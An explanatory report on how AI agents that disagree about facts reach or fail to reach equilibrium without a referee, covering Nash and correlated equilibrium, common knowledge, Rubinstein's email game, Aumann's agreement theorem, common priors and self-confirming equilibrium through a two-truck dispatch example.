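# How AI agents that disagree about shared facts settle into equilibrium, or fail to, without a referee

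## Games, equilibrium and the jobs a referee does

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Economists developed most of it with people and firms in mind, and computer scientists now apply it to software agents that schedule, bargain or trade on someone's behalf. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Textbooks usually assume that participants already share a description of the situation. In practice, that description has often come from an outside party, such as an air traffic controller who assigns runways, a regulator who publishes rules or a court that enforces contracts.

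This report examines what happens when several AI agents interact repeatedly without a referee. Each agent acts on its own world model, an internal account of how the world and the other agents behave, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Nobody outside the group tells the agents the facts, advises them or rules on their disputes. "Equilibrium without a referee" is a description of this situation, not an established technical term. The established terms name particular kinds of equilibrium that can arise in it. In this report, an agent "believes" or "expects" something only to the degree that its model gives it a high probability.

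### Two trucks and a bridge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. That number is the player's payoff. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, and a mixed strategy gives each action a probability.

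Suppose that two firms have each built an agent that dispatches one truck every morning. Each agent chooses the north road or the south road before it can see the other's choice. South pays 2 whatever the other agent does. The north road crosses a bridge and leads to a job that needs both trucks, so north pays 4 if the other truck also goes north and the bridge is open, and −6 otherwise. On a morning when the bridge is open the payoffs are these, with the first agent's payoff written first:

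| | Second agent goes north | Second agent goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First agent goes north | 4, 4 | −6, 2 |
| First agent goes south | 2, −6 | 2, 2 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff against what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Write a* for the combination of actions, aᵢ* for player i's part in it and a₋ᵢ* for everyone else's. The condition is then

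uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every action aᵢ open to it.

With the bridge open, north–north is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to south would get 2 instead of 4. South–south is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to north would get −6 instead of 2. With the bridge closed, an agent that chooses north always gets −6, so south–south is the only equilibrium.

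Suppose an agent is unsure, and let p be the probability it gives to the bridge being open and the other agent going north. Going north then has an expected payoff of 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, while going south has a certain payoff of 2. North is a best response only when 10p − 6 ≥ 2, which means p ≥ 0.8. This threshold is hard to meet because p is the probability that the bridge is open multiplied by the probability that the other agent goes north if it is. An agent that puts both at 0.9 gets 0.81 and goes north. If it puts the first at 0.85 and the second still at 0.9, it gets about 0.77 and goes south. When the probability of an open bridge is below 0.8, the agent goes south even if it is certain that the other agent would take an open bridge.

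The same number gives a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If both agents know that the bridge is open and each goes north with probability 0.8, each is indifferent between the roads. Each then has an expected payoff of 2, no more than it would get by always going south.

Because the trucks leave every morning, this is a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game many times and each can base today's action on what it has seen so far. A strategy becomes a rule from histories to actions, such as "go north until the other truck goes south, then go south for good". Theorists usually add up player i's payoffs as Σ δᵗuᵢ(aᵗ), where aᵗ is the play on day t and δ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later days count for less.

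### Priors

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possibilities before it sees the evidence. Bayesian updating turns the prior into new probabilities by the rule

P(open | report) = P(report | open) × P(open) / P(report).

Suppose both agents read the same road report, which is right nine times in ten, and today it lists the bridge as open. An agent whose prior for an open bridge was 0.5 correctly updates to 0.9, while one whose prior was 0.2 correctly updates to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The first will go north if it is at least 89 per cent sure that the other would cross an open bridge, but the second will stay south even if it is certain that the other would.

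In 1967–68, John Harsanyi introduced the Bayesian game, which is now game theory's standard way to handle players who are unsure of the payoffs. Each player has a "type" that stands for its private information, chance draws the types, and each player updates a prior over them before it acts. Theorists nearly always assume that the prior is common. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) defines players as having a common prior if every difference between their probabilities comes from a difference in their information, as if they had started with the same information and probabilities and then learned different things. The two dispatch agents don't have a common prior in this sense, because they read the same report and still disagree.

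### What a referee would do for them

From here on, a referee is an outside party that does at least one of three jobs: it announces facts to all players, recommends actions, or settles disputes and enforces the result. Game theory has a standard assumption that stands in for each job.

Game theorists replace the referee's announcement of facts with the assumption that the game is common knowledge and the players share a prior. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If a referee declares in front of both agents that the bridge is open, they play the game in the payoff table above and no longer disagree over priors. It is less clear than it once seemed how much of this a theory of equilibrium needs. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that common knowledge of the model underlies all of game theory. Eight years later Aumann and Brandenburger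 withdrew the claim, having found that their own theorems required each player to know the payoffs but did not require the payoffs to be common knowledge.

The announcement still leaves two equilibria in pure strategies, north–north and south–south, and nothing in the payoffs tells an agent which one the other has in mind. Somebody has to recommend. Theory assigns this job to a mediator, and the solution concept that goes with it is correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which each player does best to follow the action that a shared signal or mediator recommends to it. The mediator draws a combination of actions a from a distribution p that the players know, and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

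Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the possible actions of the others. Put in terms of the trucks, with the bridge open, an agent should obey the word "north" only if the mediator also says "north" to the other agent on at least 80 per cent of the mornings when it says so to this one.

A mediator can do more than choose between existing equilibria. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, go back to a game from the 1974 paper in which Aumann introduced the idea:

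| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The best Nash equilibrium pays each player 14/3, a little under 4.7. A mediator can improve on this by picking top–left, top–right or bottom–left with equal probability and privately telling each player which move to make. If the row player hears "top", the column player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Top is then worth 4 on average, bottom 3.5 and middle 1.5, so the row player follows the advice. If the row player hears "bottom", the column player must have heard "left", and bottom pays 7. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Both therefore follow the advice and expect 5 each, which no Nash equilibrium provides. The messages must be private because a row player who knew the draw was top–left would switch to bottom.

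People seem to take such advice. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, the vast majority of subjects followed a mediator's recommendations, though their reasons are hard to separate.

The mediator need not be a separate party if the players' beliefs are orderly enough. Aumann showed in 1987 that players who share a prior, and have common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff, produce exactly the outcomes of correlated equilibria. This result depends heavily on the common prior. Without it, we can conclude only that each player's choice is rationalizable, meaning roughly that it is a best response to some belief consistent with everyone's being rational. In the truck game with an open bridge, that rules out nothing, because north and south are each a best response to some expectation about the other player.

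Another of Forges and Ray's examples, originally from Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial in 1978, shows the difference between advising players and enforcing an agreement. The game has a single correlated equilibrium, which gives each player a payoff of 3. A mediator proposes to choose at random among three combinations of actions with payoffs of (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), for an average of 4 each. The scheme fails as advice because the player who stands to get 2 can work out from its own recommendation what the other has been told, and can raise its payoff to 4 by doing something else. The scheme can work if each player can commit to it before the draw, so that the chosen actions are carried out whatever the player later prefers. If one player commits, the other expects 4 from doing the same and at most 8/3 from refusing. Both therefore commit voluntarily, but without a referee they have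 no way to make the commitment binding.

This is the assumption of enforceable agreements, and the north road example illustrates it too. Suppose the firms agree to go north whenever the bridge is open, and a referee fines any agent that goes south when it is open by an amount f. Going south then yields 2 − f, and the threshold for going north drops from 0.8 to 0.8 − f/10. A fine of 3 lowers it to 0.5, and a fine of more than 8 makes north the better choice whatever the agent expects the other to do. The referee must also be able to establish whether the bridge was open, since an agent that went south has an incentive to claim that it was closed.

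### Equilibrium without an enforcer

A Nash equilibrium holds without fines or courts to enforce it, provided both agents expect the same equilibrium. If the bridge is open and both expect north–north, for example, each goes north in its own interest.

Aumann and Brandenburger specified what knowledge is enough for a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form an equilibrium. The conditions are more demanding when players have only conjectures, meaning probabilities over what the others will do. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know each other's conjectures. With three or more, the theorem also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. These conditions are sufficient but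 not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong with three players and no common prior. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if the choices match, Colin wins if they differ, and each regards the other's choice as a fair coin. Matt, who watches, can take a sure 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 or nothing. He also regards each choice as a fair coin, but he thinks the two match three times in four, so he expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. All three know one another's beliefs, know that they all know them, and so on. Each acts sensibly given their own beliefs. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because two independent fair coins match only half the time, which makes the bet worth 1.5, less than the sure 2.

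Critics of Nash equilibrium have long asked how players who choose simultaneously could form correct expectations about each other's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Tan and Werlang (1988) and gives the usual reply that a shared history or culture can supply those expectations, especially in coordination games. Two agents from different firms have no shared history of play when they first meet.

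### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

When people speak of agents in "inconsistent equilibria" they may mean either of two situations. Neither has a settled name, so the names here are descriptive labels. (Harsanyi's own word for having a common prior was "consistency", which is a different thing again.)

A conflicting-belief equilibrium is a stable pattern of play supported by beliefs that cannot all be true. Suppose the first agent believes the bridge is closed, while the second believes it is open and predicts that the first will go south. Both go south. Each receives the payoff of 2 it predicted, and neither truck reaches the bridge, so the disagreement can last for years. If the bridge is in fact open, each agent forgoes 2 a morning. The theory of self-confirming equilibrium deals with play of this kind, in which nothing a player observes contradicts its beliefs. *A Survey on Hypergame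 Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a "hypergame" by writing down a separate version of the game for each player. A combination of actions is a hypergame Nash equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own version. South–south qualifies because it is the only equilibrium of the game with a closed bridge and one of the equilibria of the game with an open one.

An equilibrium mismatch arises when each agent plays its part in a different equilibrium, so their combined choices don't form one. This can happen even when the agents agree about the bridge. If both know it is open, but the first expects both trucks to go north and the second expects both to go south, the first drives north alone and gets −6 while the second gets 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a starker case, in which two players get 2 each if they meet at one point, 1 each if they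 meet at another and nothing if they miss. Ann is certain that Bob will choose the poorer meeting point, and Bob is certain that Ann will choose the better one. Each rationally goes where they expect the other to be, so they miss each other and get nothing.

Bad luck can look like a mismatch from outside. In the mixed equilibrium, where each truck goes north with probability 0.8, the trucks take different roads on 32 per cent of mornings even though each agent has the other's probabilities exactly right. A true mismatch comes from wrong expectations, and at least one agent finds out the same day, but that may not be enough to fix it. If the first truck went north and the second went south, and each agent now picks the road the other took yesterday, they miss again and go on swapping roads every morning, at an average payoff of −2 each.

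## Why a fact known to every agent may still not be common knowledge

Two dispatch agents that keep missing each other can try to fix this by exchanging messages before the trucks leave. Messages can give both agents the same facts, but making those facts common knowledge is harder.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define it for networks of processors. They write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows the fact φ", which requires φ to be true in every situation that agent i can't tell apart from the actual one. Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ:

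Eφ = K₁φ ∧ K₂φ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφ.

Applying E again gives E²φ, which means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on upwards. Common knowledge requires every level at once:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Even if two agents both know φ, the first may be unable to rule out that the second doesn't know it. Then E²φ (everyone knows that everyone knows φ) is false. Longer chains of such doubts make higher levels false, and a failure at any level is enough to rule out common knowledge.

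An old puzzle shows how much it can matter whether agents know what other agents know. Alice and Bob are the only two children in a group with mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except its own. Their father tells the whole group that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are. Alice and Bob both already knew that somebody was muddy. But Alice thought her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud, so she did not know that Bob knew. After the announcement, she knows that he does. When Bob answers "no" to the first question, she works out that he must see mud on her. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question. If the father had told each child privately, Alice and Bob would have kept answering "no", because neither would have known that the other knew.

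The father does the first of a referee's jobs, and it matters that he does it in front of everyone. Members of a group can also have common knowledge by belonging to it, as licensed drivers do of the meaning of a red light. Similarly, designers can put the same information into every software agent before it joins the system. Processors that draw all their knowledge from one shared memory have common knowledge of its contents, while those with separate memories have to send messages.

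### A channel that can lose messages

In 1978 Jim Gray posed the problem of two generals camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but can't be sure the message arrived until the second acknowledges it. The second can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, and so needs the first to acknowledge that.

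Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. With no messages delivered, the second general has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now assume that k messages are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 are. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the protocol must guarantee that both attack or neither does, the other general has to attack even if the last message is lost. That message therefore makes no difference, so k messages would be enough, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds even if every message arrives, because the generals must still allow for the possibility that one doesn't.

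*Common knowledge revisited* gives a general theorem that in systems that do not guarantee message delivery, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. According to Halpern and Moses, a group may still safely act as if a fact were common knowledge, provided that its members will never encounter anything that contradicts the assumption.

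Unlike the generals, the dispatch agents don't insist on certainty. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent goes north if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the bridge is open and the other truck is going north. One might expect a long run of confirmations to make them that sure.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a fact known to every agent may still not be common knowledge. In the game, only one of two players learns which coordination game they are playing. Suppose the bridge is open on half of all mornings and only the first agent can see whether it is open. If it is, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message, the second's computer automatically confirms it, the first's confirms the confirmation, and so on. The channel loses each message with probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages its own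 computer has sent and chooses a road.

An agent that sees a closed bridge goes south. If the second agent has received no message, either the bridge is closed, which has prior probability ½, or it is open and the first message was lost, which has prior probability ε/2. Given that no message arrived, the probability that the bridge is open is ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ½, so the second agent goes south too.

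Next, take the first agent when it has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the channel lost its message, with probability ε, or the message arrived and the channel lost the reply, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that its own message was lost is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is more than one half. In that case the second agent has received nothing and is going south. The first agent can therefore give less than one half to the second's going north, well short of 0.8, and it goes south even though it can see that the bridge is open.

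The second agent faces the same calculation when it has sent one reply and heard nothing more. Its reply was lost with probability 1/(2 − ε), in which case the first agent is in the position just described and goes south, so the second agent goes south too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. If the channel loses one message in a hundred, an average of 99 get through on a morning when the bridge is open. After that many messages, both agents know that the bridge is open, and know that the other knows, dozens of levels deep, but south–south is still the only equilibrium.

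*Faulty Communication* reports that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. But it depends on both agents carrying the reasoning through every step and expecting the other to do the same. An agent that expected the other to go north after ten messages would itself go north after eleven.

### Near-certainty of the right kind

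The confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose the first agent's computer sends a single message when the bridge is open, and nobody replies. With ε at 0.01, the first agent is 99 per cent sure that its message arrived. If the second agent goes north whenever it gets the message, the first expects 10 × 0.99 − 6, or 3.9, from going north, compared with 2 from going south. Once the second agent has the message, it can be sure that the bridge is open and that the first agent is going north. So there is an equilibrium in which the trucks meet on 99 per cent of the mornings when the bridge is open.

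Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, supplied the concept that separates the two cases, common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if every agent gives it a probability of at least p, every agent gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. Equivalently, an event is common p-belief if a situation holds which, whenever it occurs, leaves each agent giving a probability of at least p both to the event and to the situation itself. With a single message, the situation "the bridge is open and the message arrived" passes this test at p = 0.99.

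For the dispatch agents, common 0.8-belief is enough if an agent never goes north without knowing that the bridge is open, as in the single-message scheme. That scheme would still work on a channel that lost one message in five. If the agents can also be mistaken about the bridge, common 0.9-belief is enough, because two events that each have probability at least 0.9 occur together with probability at least 0.8.

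A long exchange of confirmations fails this test. An agent that has sent fifty messages is certain of the lower levels (the bridge is open, the other knows it, and so on), but it thinks its latest message was more likely lost than delivered, so at some level its probability falls from 1 to less than one half. A single message leaves a doubt of one per cent, which doesn't grow at higher levels. Morris (1999) shows in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that two people with no information and a shared prior of 0.99 for some event have common 0.99-belief in it. If they then receive information with the structure of the e-mail exchange, the event is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

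Morris also shows that it isn't enough to check the levels along a single chain, in which the first agent gives probability p to the event, to the second agent's doing the same, to the second agent's believing that the first does, and so on. An event can pass this weaker test almost always without ever being common p-belief, because common p-belief requires beliefs at each level about what both agents believe, and an agent can give 0.9 to each of two statements but less than 0.9 to both being true. When there are only finitely many possible states, a high enough probability along the chains does guarantee common p-belief, but it may have to be very close to 1. With ten states, Morris's bound requires about 0.9998 to guarantee common 0.8-belief.

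A mediator who informs both agents in the same way avoids the problem. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that Rubinstein's players can coordinate with such a mediator if the chance of a message failing is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. If the mediator sent each dispatch agent a separate message whenever the bridge was open, and the losses were independent, the limit would again be one in five.

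### Agreeing on the facts

The same lossy channel interferes much less with agreement about facts. In the e-mail game, both agents usually know that the bridge is open and disagree only about what the other will do. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 explains why disagreement about facts should be hard to sustain. As Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) restate it in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, if two agents with a common prior receive different information, and the probabilities q₁ and q₂ they then assign to an event A are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂.

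To prove this, let B be the set of states that the agents commonly know they are in. B consists of whole blocks of states that the first agent can't tell apart. That agent assigns A probability q₁ in each block, so the average over B, P(A | B), is also q₁. The same argument with the second agent's blocks gives P(A | B) = q₂. Both agents share the prior P, so q₁ = q₂.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later turned this into a conversation in which the agents take turns announcing their current estimates. Suppose there are nine equally likely road conditions, and the bridge is closed only in conditions 3 and 4. From its sensor, the first agent learns only whether the condition is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The second learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The true condition is 1.

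- The first agent announces 2/3 for an open bridge. This rules out 7–9, where it would have announced 1, but the second agent knew that already.
- The second agent announces 1/2, which reveals that the condition is in 1–4.
- The first agent announces 2/3 again. If its sensor had shown 4–6, it would now know that the condition was 4 and would announce 0. The second agent can therefore rule out condition 4, and moves to 2/3.

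Neither agent described its evidence. The first agent made the same announcement twice, word for word, and the repetition settled the matter.

Approximate versions of the theorem also hold. Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, proved that if the two estimates are common p-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − p (0.2 when p = 0.8), half the gap that Monderer and Samet had allowed. Pawlowitsch and colleagues extend bounds of this kind to conversations over noisy channels. Morris found that approximate agreement needs only a weak form of common p-belief, in which the agents would have common p-belief if they ignored some of their information. The dispatch agents in the e-mail game meet this condition because they would have common p-belief if they ignored the confirmations.

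Agents can agree on an estimate without using all the information they hold between them. Suppose that two agents each privately see the flip of a different fair coin, and the bridge is open exactly when the coins match. Each announces a probability of 1/2 that the bridge is open, neither learns anything, and they agree at once, although their combined information would settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition that excludes such cases: roughly, that each agent's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's. Under that condition, any protocol that brings the agents to agree also brings them close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything. The guarantees are weaker when agents exchange opinions about the best action instead of probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based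 Coarsening* (2026) shows that such agents may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even in games that a better protocol could solve with little communication.

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, each as short as two bits. To agree to within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability takes on the order of 2,000 messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Roughly speaking, each announcement made while they still disagree shifts somebody's estimate, and the shifts add to a total that can't exceed 1, so there can't be many large ones. Aaronson concluded that the length of such conversations doesn't explain why honest, rational people disagree, though he had expected it to. For N agents on a network where any two are at most d links apart, the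 bound becomes Nd²/(δε²).

Computation is a more serious obstacle. Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes a number of steps exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about eight billion for the same targets. As Aaronson says, the method isn't practical. The agents must also be honest, know how each other's information depends on the state of the world, and share a prior.

### Must rational agents share a prior?

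Separately trained agents are most likely to fail the last of these conditions. The two dispatch agents described earlier reached estimates of 0.9 and about 0.69 from the same road report because their priors differed. If their priors and the report are common knowledge, each can calculate the other's estimate before hearing it. The announcements then carry no information, and the agents can repeat 0.9 and 0.69 forever. Aumann's proof fails here because the two averages no longer use the same P.

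Defenders of the common prior reply that differences like this are really differences in information. Aaronson recounts a version of the argument that he credits to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people have different priors, something caused the difference, such as their friends or schooling. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their seemingly different priors come from updating one prior on different experiences. At the limit, defenders can extend the argument to genes by asking why anyone should favour a prior that they would not have held with different genes.

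The cause of a software agent's prior is easier to name, since it is the agent's training. An agent that accepted the argument would treat its own prior as one of many that training might have given it, and would move towards the other agent's. But to reach the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires, both agents would already have to share a prior over how training produces priors. The argument gives a reason to want a common prior at that earlier stage, but doesn't supply one. This matters because, as *Rationality Requires Common Priors* acknowledges, disagreement is easy to justify once priors may differ.

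Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that rational people can have different preferences, yet in most models of differing information require them to start from the same probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the standard foundation for both preferences and probabilities, derives utilities and probabilities for each decision-maker separately, so the consistency of one agent's beliefs is no reason to expect them to match another's.

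A more practical defence of common priors is that without them a theory could explain any behaviour. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* takes up Morris's reply that this is untrue, and looks for results that still hold when priors differ. Agents with different priors must still update correctly and choose a best response, which rules out a great deal of behaviour. For instance, if the bridge is visibly closed, neither truck will go north, whatever its priors.

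It would also be hard to find out whether two agents share a prior by questioning them. Lipman (2003) showed that a common prior places only very weak restrictions on any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs, so settling the question requires the whole infinite hierarchy. Dropping the common-prior assumption is therefore almost the same as replacing common knowledge with a high but finite level of mutual knowledge. In the e-mail game, that seemingly small change kept both trucks on the south road.

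Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, estimates what agreement costs when the agents, human or artificial, start without a common prior. N agents must agree to within ε on each of M objectives, with probability at least 1 − δ, and D is the number of possible states of the task. Even for fully rational agents with unlimited computing power, the guarantee requires up to

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

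messages, where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". In the other direction, Nayebi proves a lower bound of MN² log(1/ε) bits, again up to a constant. The lower bound means that doubling the number of agents at least quadruples the communication needed in the hardest cases, however capable the agents are. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, again identifies the numbers of objectives, agents and states as the basic obstacles.

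Unlike Aaronson's bound, Nayebi's has a term that depends on D, the number of states. With thirty yes-or-no facts about the roads, D is about a billion. For two agents and one objective, the first term alone is then about four billion messages, compared with Aaronson's 2,000 or so with a common prior. The lower bound for the same case is only about 13 bits, so a much better protocol than Nayebi's may exist.

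## Beliefs that repeated play never tests

Two agents with different priors can exchange estimates forever without agreeing. They also send out trucks every morning, and whether that experience settles their disagreement depends on what each agent sees, which depends on the road it chooses.

In the example from the first section, two agents both go south every morning, the first because it wrongly believes the bridge is closed and the second because it expects the first to go south. After each trip, each agent sees only which road the other truck took and its own payoff. The payoff from going south is 2 whether the bridge is open or closed, so neither observation gives any information about the bridge. Under Bayes' rule, both agents' beliefs therefore stay the same, and both go south again the next morning.

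Repeated play can leave the first agent's belief unchanged even if the agent isn't certain. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the bridge is open, and that the second agent would go south either way. A payoff of 2 then has probability 1 whether the bridge is open or closed, so the updated probability that the bridge is open is (1 × 0.2)/1, which is still 0.2. It would still be 0.2 after ten thousand mornings with the same payoff.

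### Self-confirming and subjective equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this kind of stable play in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others' play, and those beliefs are correct in every situation that arises when all the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about situations that never arise can be false, and different players can be wrong in different ways. Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about those situations.

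The original definition lets players see the moves in each round. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, extended it to players who may see less, and who may be wrong about facts as well as about each other. Let θ be the fact in question, such as the state of the bridge. Chance draws it afresh each round with true probabilities p(θ). After the round, player i sees a signal yᵢ(a, θ), which may include the others' actions, its own payoff, both or neither. Player i has a belief μᵢ about the fact and a conjecture σ̂₋ᵢ about the others' strategies, which are really σ₋ᵢ. If nobody has private information before acting, the strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium when two conditions hold for every player i and every action aᵢ that it ever takes:

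- aᵢ maximises Σ μᵢ(θ) σ̂₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ), the payoff that player i expects;
- for every signal y, Σ μᵢ(θ) σ̂₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = Σ p(θ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ), where both sums run over the combinations of a₋ᵢ and θ that would show y to player i after it takes aᵢ.

Under the second condition, each signal occurs exactly as often as the player expects. The condition covers only actions the player takes, so it allows a truck that always goes south to expect anything from going north. With private information, the same conditions apply to each type of player, and players must also be right about how often they are of each type.

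How much self-confirming equilibrium rules out therefore depends on the signals players receive. Dekel and colleagues show that if players see the fact itself after every round, their beliefs about it must match the true probabilities. If they see nothing, any behaviour can last unless some alternative would have been better whatever happened. Between these extremes, the concept still rules some behaviour out. In their review *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out that purely speculative trade can't survive in a self-confirming equilibrium, because somebody has to lose and will notice. In all these cases, evidence could correct the players' false beliefs if they saw it, unlike the false beliefs of agents whose models exclude the truth.

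Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer defined a similar concept, subjective equilibrium, in 1993. Each player chooses a strategy for the whole repeated game that maximises its discounted payoff, given its beliefs about the others' strategies. Those beliefs may be false, but they must give every possible course of play the same probability as the true strategies do.

For example, suppose both agents know that the bridge is open. Each follows the rule "go south until the other truck goes north, then go north from then on", but each believes that the other will go south forever whatever happens. Both go south, as both predicted. If either went north one morning, it would get −6 instead of 2, a loss of 8. From the next morning the other truck would join it, and each would get 4 instead of 2. That gain totals 2δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 8 whenever δ is above 0.8 and reaches 198 when δ is 0.99. But neither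 agent has any reason to expect the gain, because what it sees each morning matches its prediction.

### Three players and two predictions

In both of these truck examples, correct beliefs could have produced the same behaviour. South–south is a Nash equilibrium when the bridge is open, so two fully informed agents that expected each other to go south would also go south. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps devised a game with an outcome that can occur only if the players hold contradictory beliefs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) analyses a version of it.

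Player 1 chooses whether to stay or leave. If player 1 stays, player 2 makes the same choice. If either leaves, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of them left. The first two players' payoffs are these:

| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1 | 1 |
| One leaves and player 3 chooses L | 3 | 0 |
| One leaves and player 3 chooses R | 0 | 3 |

Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 assign to L. Player 1 expects 3q₁ from leaving, so it stays only if 3q₁ ≤ 1, or q₁ ≤ 1/3. Player 2 expects 3(1 − q₂) from leaving, so it stays only if q₂ ≥ 2/3. If player 1 expects R and player 2 expects L, both stay. Player 3 then never moves, so players 1 and 2 see nothing that contradicts their predictions.

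No value of q is both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, so if players 1 and 2 shared a belief about player 3, true or false, at least one of them would leave. In a Nash equilibrium, both would have to be right about player 3 and would therefore agree. So "both stay" is not the outcome of any Nash equilibrium.

Talking could end this arrangement. If the two compared their predictions and settled on a probability of one half, each would expect 1.5 from departing, so player 1, who moves first, would depart. Player 3 would then decide which of them got 3 and which got nothing. That choice, which nobody had seen player 3 make before, would determine whether the earlier disagreement had been good or bad for player 1.

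Players 1 and 2 might avoid the contradiction by working out what player 3 wants. Dekel and colleagues defined a stricter concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, for players who know one another's payoffs and use them to predict behaviour off the path. If R is better for player 3 whoever left, both players predict R and player 2 leaves. If L is always better, both predict L and player 1 leaves. But if player 3's better choice depends on who left, knowing its payoffs isn't enough to predict its move. Player 3 has to guess who left, and players 1 and 2 may expect different guesses, so their disagreement can survive.

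### When the outcome must be a Nash outcome

With only two players and no hidden facts, this kind of contradiction can't arise. Fudenberg and Levine report that every self-confirming equilibrium of a two-player game has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, provided that each player's strategy rests on a single belief. To see why, suppose we change each player's strategy so that, in situations that never arise, the player does whatever the other expects. The actual play stays the same, but both players' beliefs are now true, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For the two agents that would each have followed the other north, this change replaces their real rules with "always go south".

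The replacement fails with three players because player 1 expects R, player 2 expects L, and player 3's single strategy can't match both. It works again if player 3 can see who left. Player 3 could then choose R after player 1 leaves and L after player 2 leaves, which would make both predictions true and "both stay" a Nash outcome. A game has "observed deviators" if the players can always tell who caused play to leave the expected path. In such games, self-confirming equilibria have Nash outcomes if each player has a single belief and treats the others' choices as independent of one another. In the first section, Matt broke the independence condition by thinking that Rowena's and Colin's coins matched three times in four.

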